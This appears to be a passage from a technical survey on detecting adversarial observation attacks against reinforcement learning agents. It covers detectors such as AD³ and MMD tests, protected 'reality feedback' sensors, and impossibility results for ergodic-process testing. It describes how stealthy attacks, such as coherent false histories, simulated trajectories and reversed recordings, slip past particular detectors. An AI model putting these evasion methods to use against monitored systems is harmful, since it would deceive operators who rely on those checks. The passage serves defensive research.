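The study is too small to establish that people can't see illusory attacks. The percentages are consistent with 54 answers for each combination of task and clip type, which corresponds to nine students instead of ten. If the answers were independent, the true percentage for illusory clips could be anywhere from about 14 points lower to 11 points higher than for normal clips. The published standard deviations don't help, because each is almost exactly a third of its mean. A 10-frame CartPole clip also gives a viewer very little information.

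### Detectors that use part of the record

Many practical detectors use only one feature of the record. They need little computation and no model of the attack, but they cannot detect an attack that preserves that feature, however long the record is.

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces AD³, a detector that looks for unusual patterns in how one of the agent's actions follows another. It suits attacks on video-game agents, where small changes to the image make the agent choose erratically. The paper's own attack adds one precomputed pattern to every image, which takes about 0.027 milliseconds and can destroy an agent's performance in the games tested. The paper claims that AD³ detects all adversarial perturbations known at the time, including its own.

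AD³ cannot detect an attack that preserves the normal pattern of actions. Suppose a vehicle steers left whenever it is right of the centre line. An attacker can report physically impossible jumps in its position without being detected, as long as the reported side of the line changes at normal intervals. A detector that modelled the vehicle's motion would catch the first jump. Tekgul and colleagues also exclude attacks that swap one video frame for another because they consider these easy to detect, which is true of an isolated swap but not of a series of swaps that forms a coherent false history.

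Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, apply the maximum mean discrepancy to the observations themselves. Using real weather and energy data, they simulated a program that charges and discharges a building's battery. An attack that aimed for the worst action at every step more than tripled power consumption but obviously distorted the observations. A subtler attack made the program switch between charging and discharging. With a well-chosen limit on the distortion, it still did considerable harm, and the test found no significant difference between the pooled observations and the originals.

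When Broda-Milian and colleagues compared the absolute changes between consecutive observations instead, the attacked data stood out. Attack B is likewise detectable only in the transitions. Comparing absolute changes also misses some attacks. The changes stay the same if the attacker adds a constant to every observation, and playing a genuine recording backwards preserves both the pooled distribution and the absolute changes. Broda-Milian and colleagues use the test to rule out trivially detectable attacks, and passing it is only weak evidence of stealth.

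A detector that predicts each observation from the previous one would detect most recordings played backwards. Neither it nor any other test on the reported observations would detect a simulated history that starts from a false but plausible state.

### A channel the attacker cannot reach

The remaining defence against a perfect attack is an observation that the attacker can't falsify, which Franzmeyer and colleagues call reality feedback. Even an inaccurate sensor can provide it. Suppose the machine has a protected sensor that gives the true state with probability 0.6 and the wrong one otherwise. If the attacker reports the states of a simulated machine, the sensor matches the report only 48% of the time, compared with 60% without an attack. This difference provides at least 0.0277 nats of information per step, so the leading-order detection delay is at most 498 steps. The battery program's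 operator could similarly compare the reported outdoor temperature and electricity price with public sources.

Detecting falsified observations doesn't by itself recover the true ones. If the attacker always swaps the names of two states, an operator who discovers this can swap them back. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) note in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks On Reinforcement Learning Systems* that most earlier attacks were deterministic and reversible in this way, and propose one that the victim provably cannot counter. An operator also can't recover the true states from reports of a simulated machine, because these contain no information about the real machine beyond what the operator already knows from the commands.

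### Without the Markov assumption

An operator who doesn't trust any Markov model, hidden or not, might assume only that the reports are stationary and ergodic. Ryabko (2012), in *Testing composite hypotheses about discrete ergodic processes*, determined which tests are possible under this assumption when observations take finitely many values. Let H₀ be a set of stationary ergodic processes that count as normal, and let all others count as attacks. A consistent test must keep the false-alarm probability at or below any chosen α for every process in H₀ and every record length. For every stationary ergodic process outside H₀, it must give the wrong answer only finitely many times as the record grows.

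Ryabko's condition concerns limits of the normal processes, which make up H₀. A process is such a limit if its probability for every finite pattern is the limit of the probabilities under a sequence of processes in H₀. Each limit is stationary but may not be ergodic, in which case it behaves like an ergodic process chosen at random once, at the start. A consistent test exists if and only if, for every limit, the chosen process is in H₀ with probability 1.

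The condition is necessary. At any fixed record length, a test that raises the alarm with probability at most α under every process in H₀ also does so under the limits of those processes. If a limit is a mixture that gives attack processes total probability p, a consistent test must eventually raise the alarm in nearly all of those cases. Its alarm probability then approaches at least p, which is impossible when α is below p.

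The condition holds if H₀ contains a single known process, so an operator who knows the exact distribution of normal reports can eventually detect every stationary ergodic attack that changes it, even if the attack is not Markov. The condition also holds if H₀ contains all ergodic Markov chains on a given finite set of states. A test of that hypothesis would detect the attacker who hides half of the Worn states, but not Attack A, whose reports are Markov. If H₀ contains the ergodic Markov chains of every finite order, no consistent test exists, because these chains can approximate any stationary process.

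The situation is worse for an operator who has only a reference record and must decide whether a new record comes from the same source. Consider a source that tosses one of two coins, with probabilities of heads 0.9 and 0.1, and switches coins with a small probability q per toss. The source is ergodic, but two independent records much shorter than 1/q come from different coins about half the time. A test that reliably distinguishes the two coins will therefore raise a false alarm with probability near 1/2. Since q can be arbitrarily small, no record length prevents these false alarms for every source.

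The test still fails if the necessary length is allowed to depend on the source. In *Discrimination between B-processes is impossible* (2010), Ryabko considers two independent sequences from B-processes, a class that includes all irreducible, aperiodic finite Markov chains and certain limits of finite-order Markov chains. He proves that no procedure for deciding whether the sequences have the same distribution has an error probability that tends to zero for every pair of B-processes as the sequences grow. Detectors that compare new data with reference data, such as those of Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, avoid this result by assuming uniform ergodicity and controlling how quickly the system mixes.

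A third recording can make the problem solvable again. *Nonparametric statistical inference for ergodic processes* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2010) gives a consistent method for deciding which of two different stationary ergodic sources produced a new recording, given a recording from each. An operator with one recording of normal operation and one of a particular attack can therefore determine, in the long run, which of the two a new recording shows. The operator doesn't need to know either distribution, but the new recording must come from one of the two sources.
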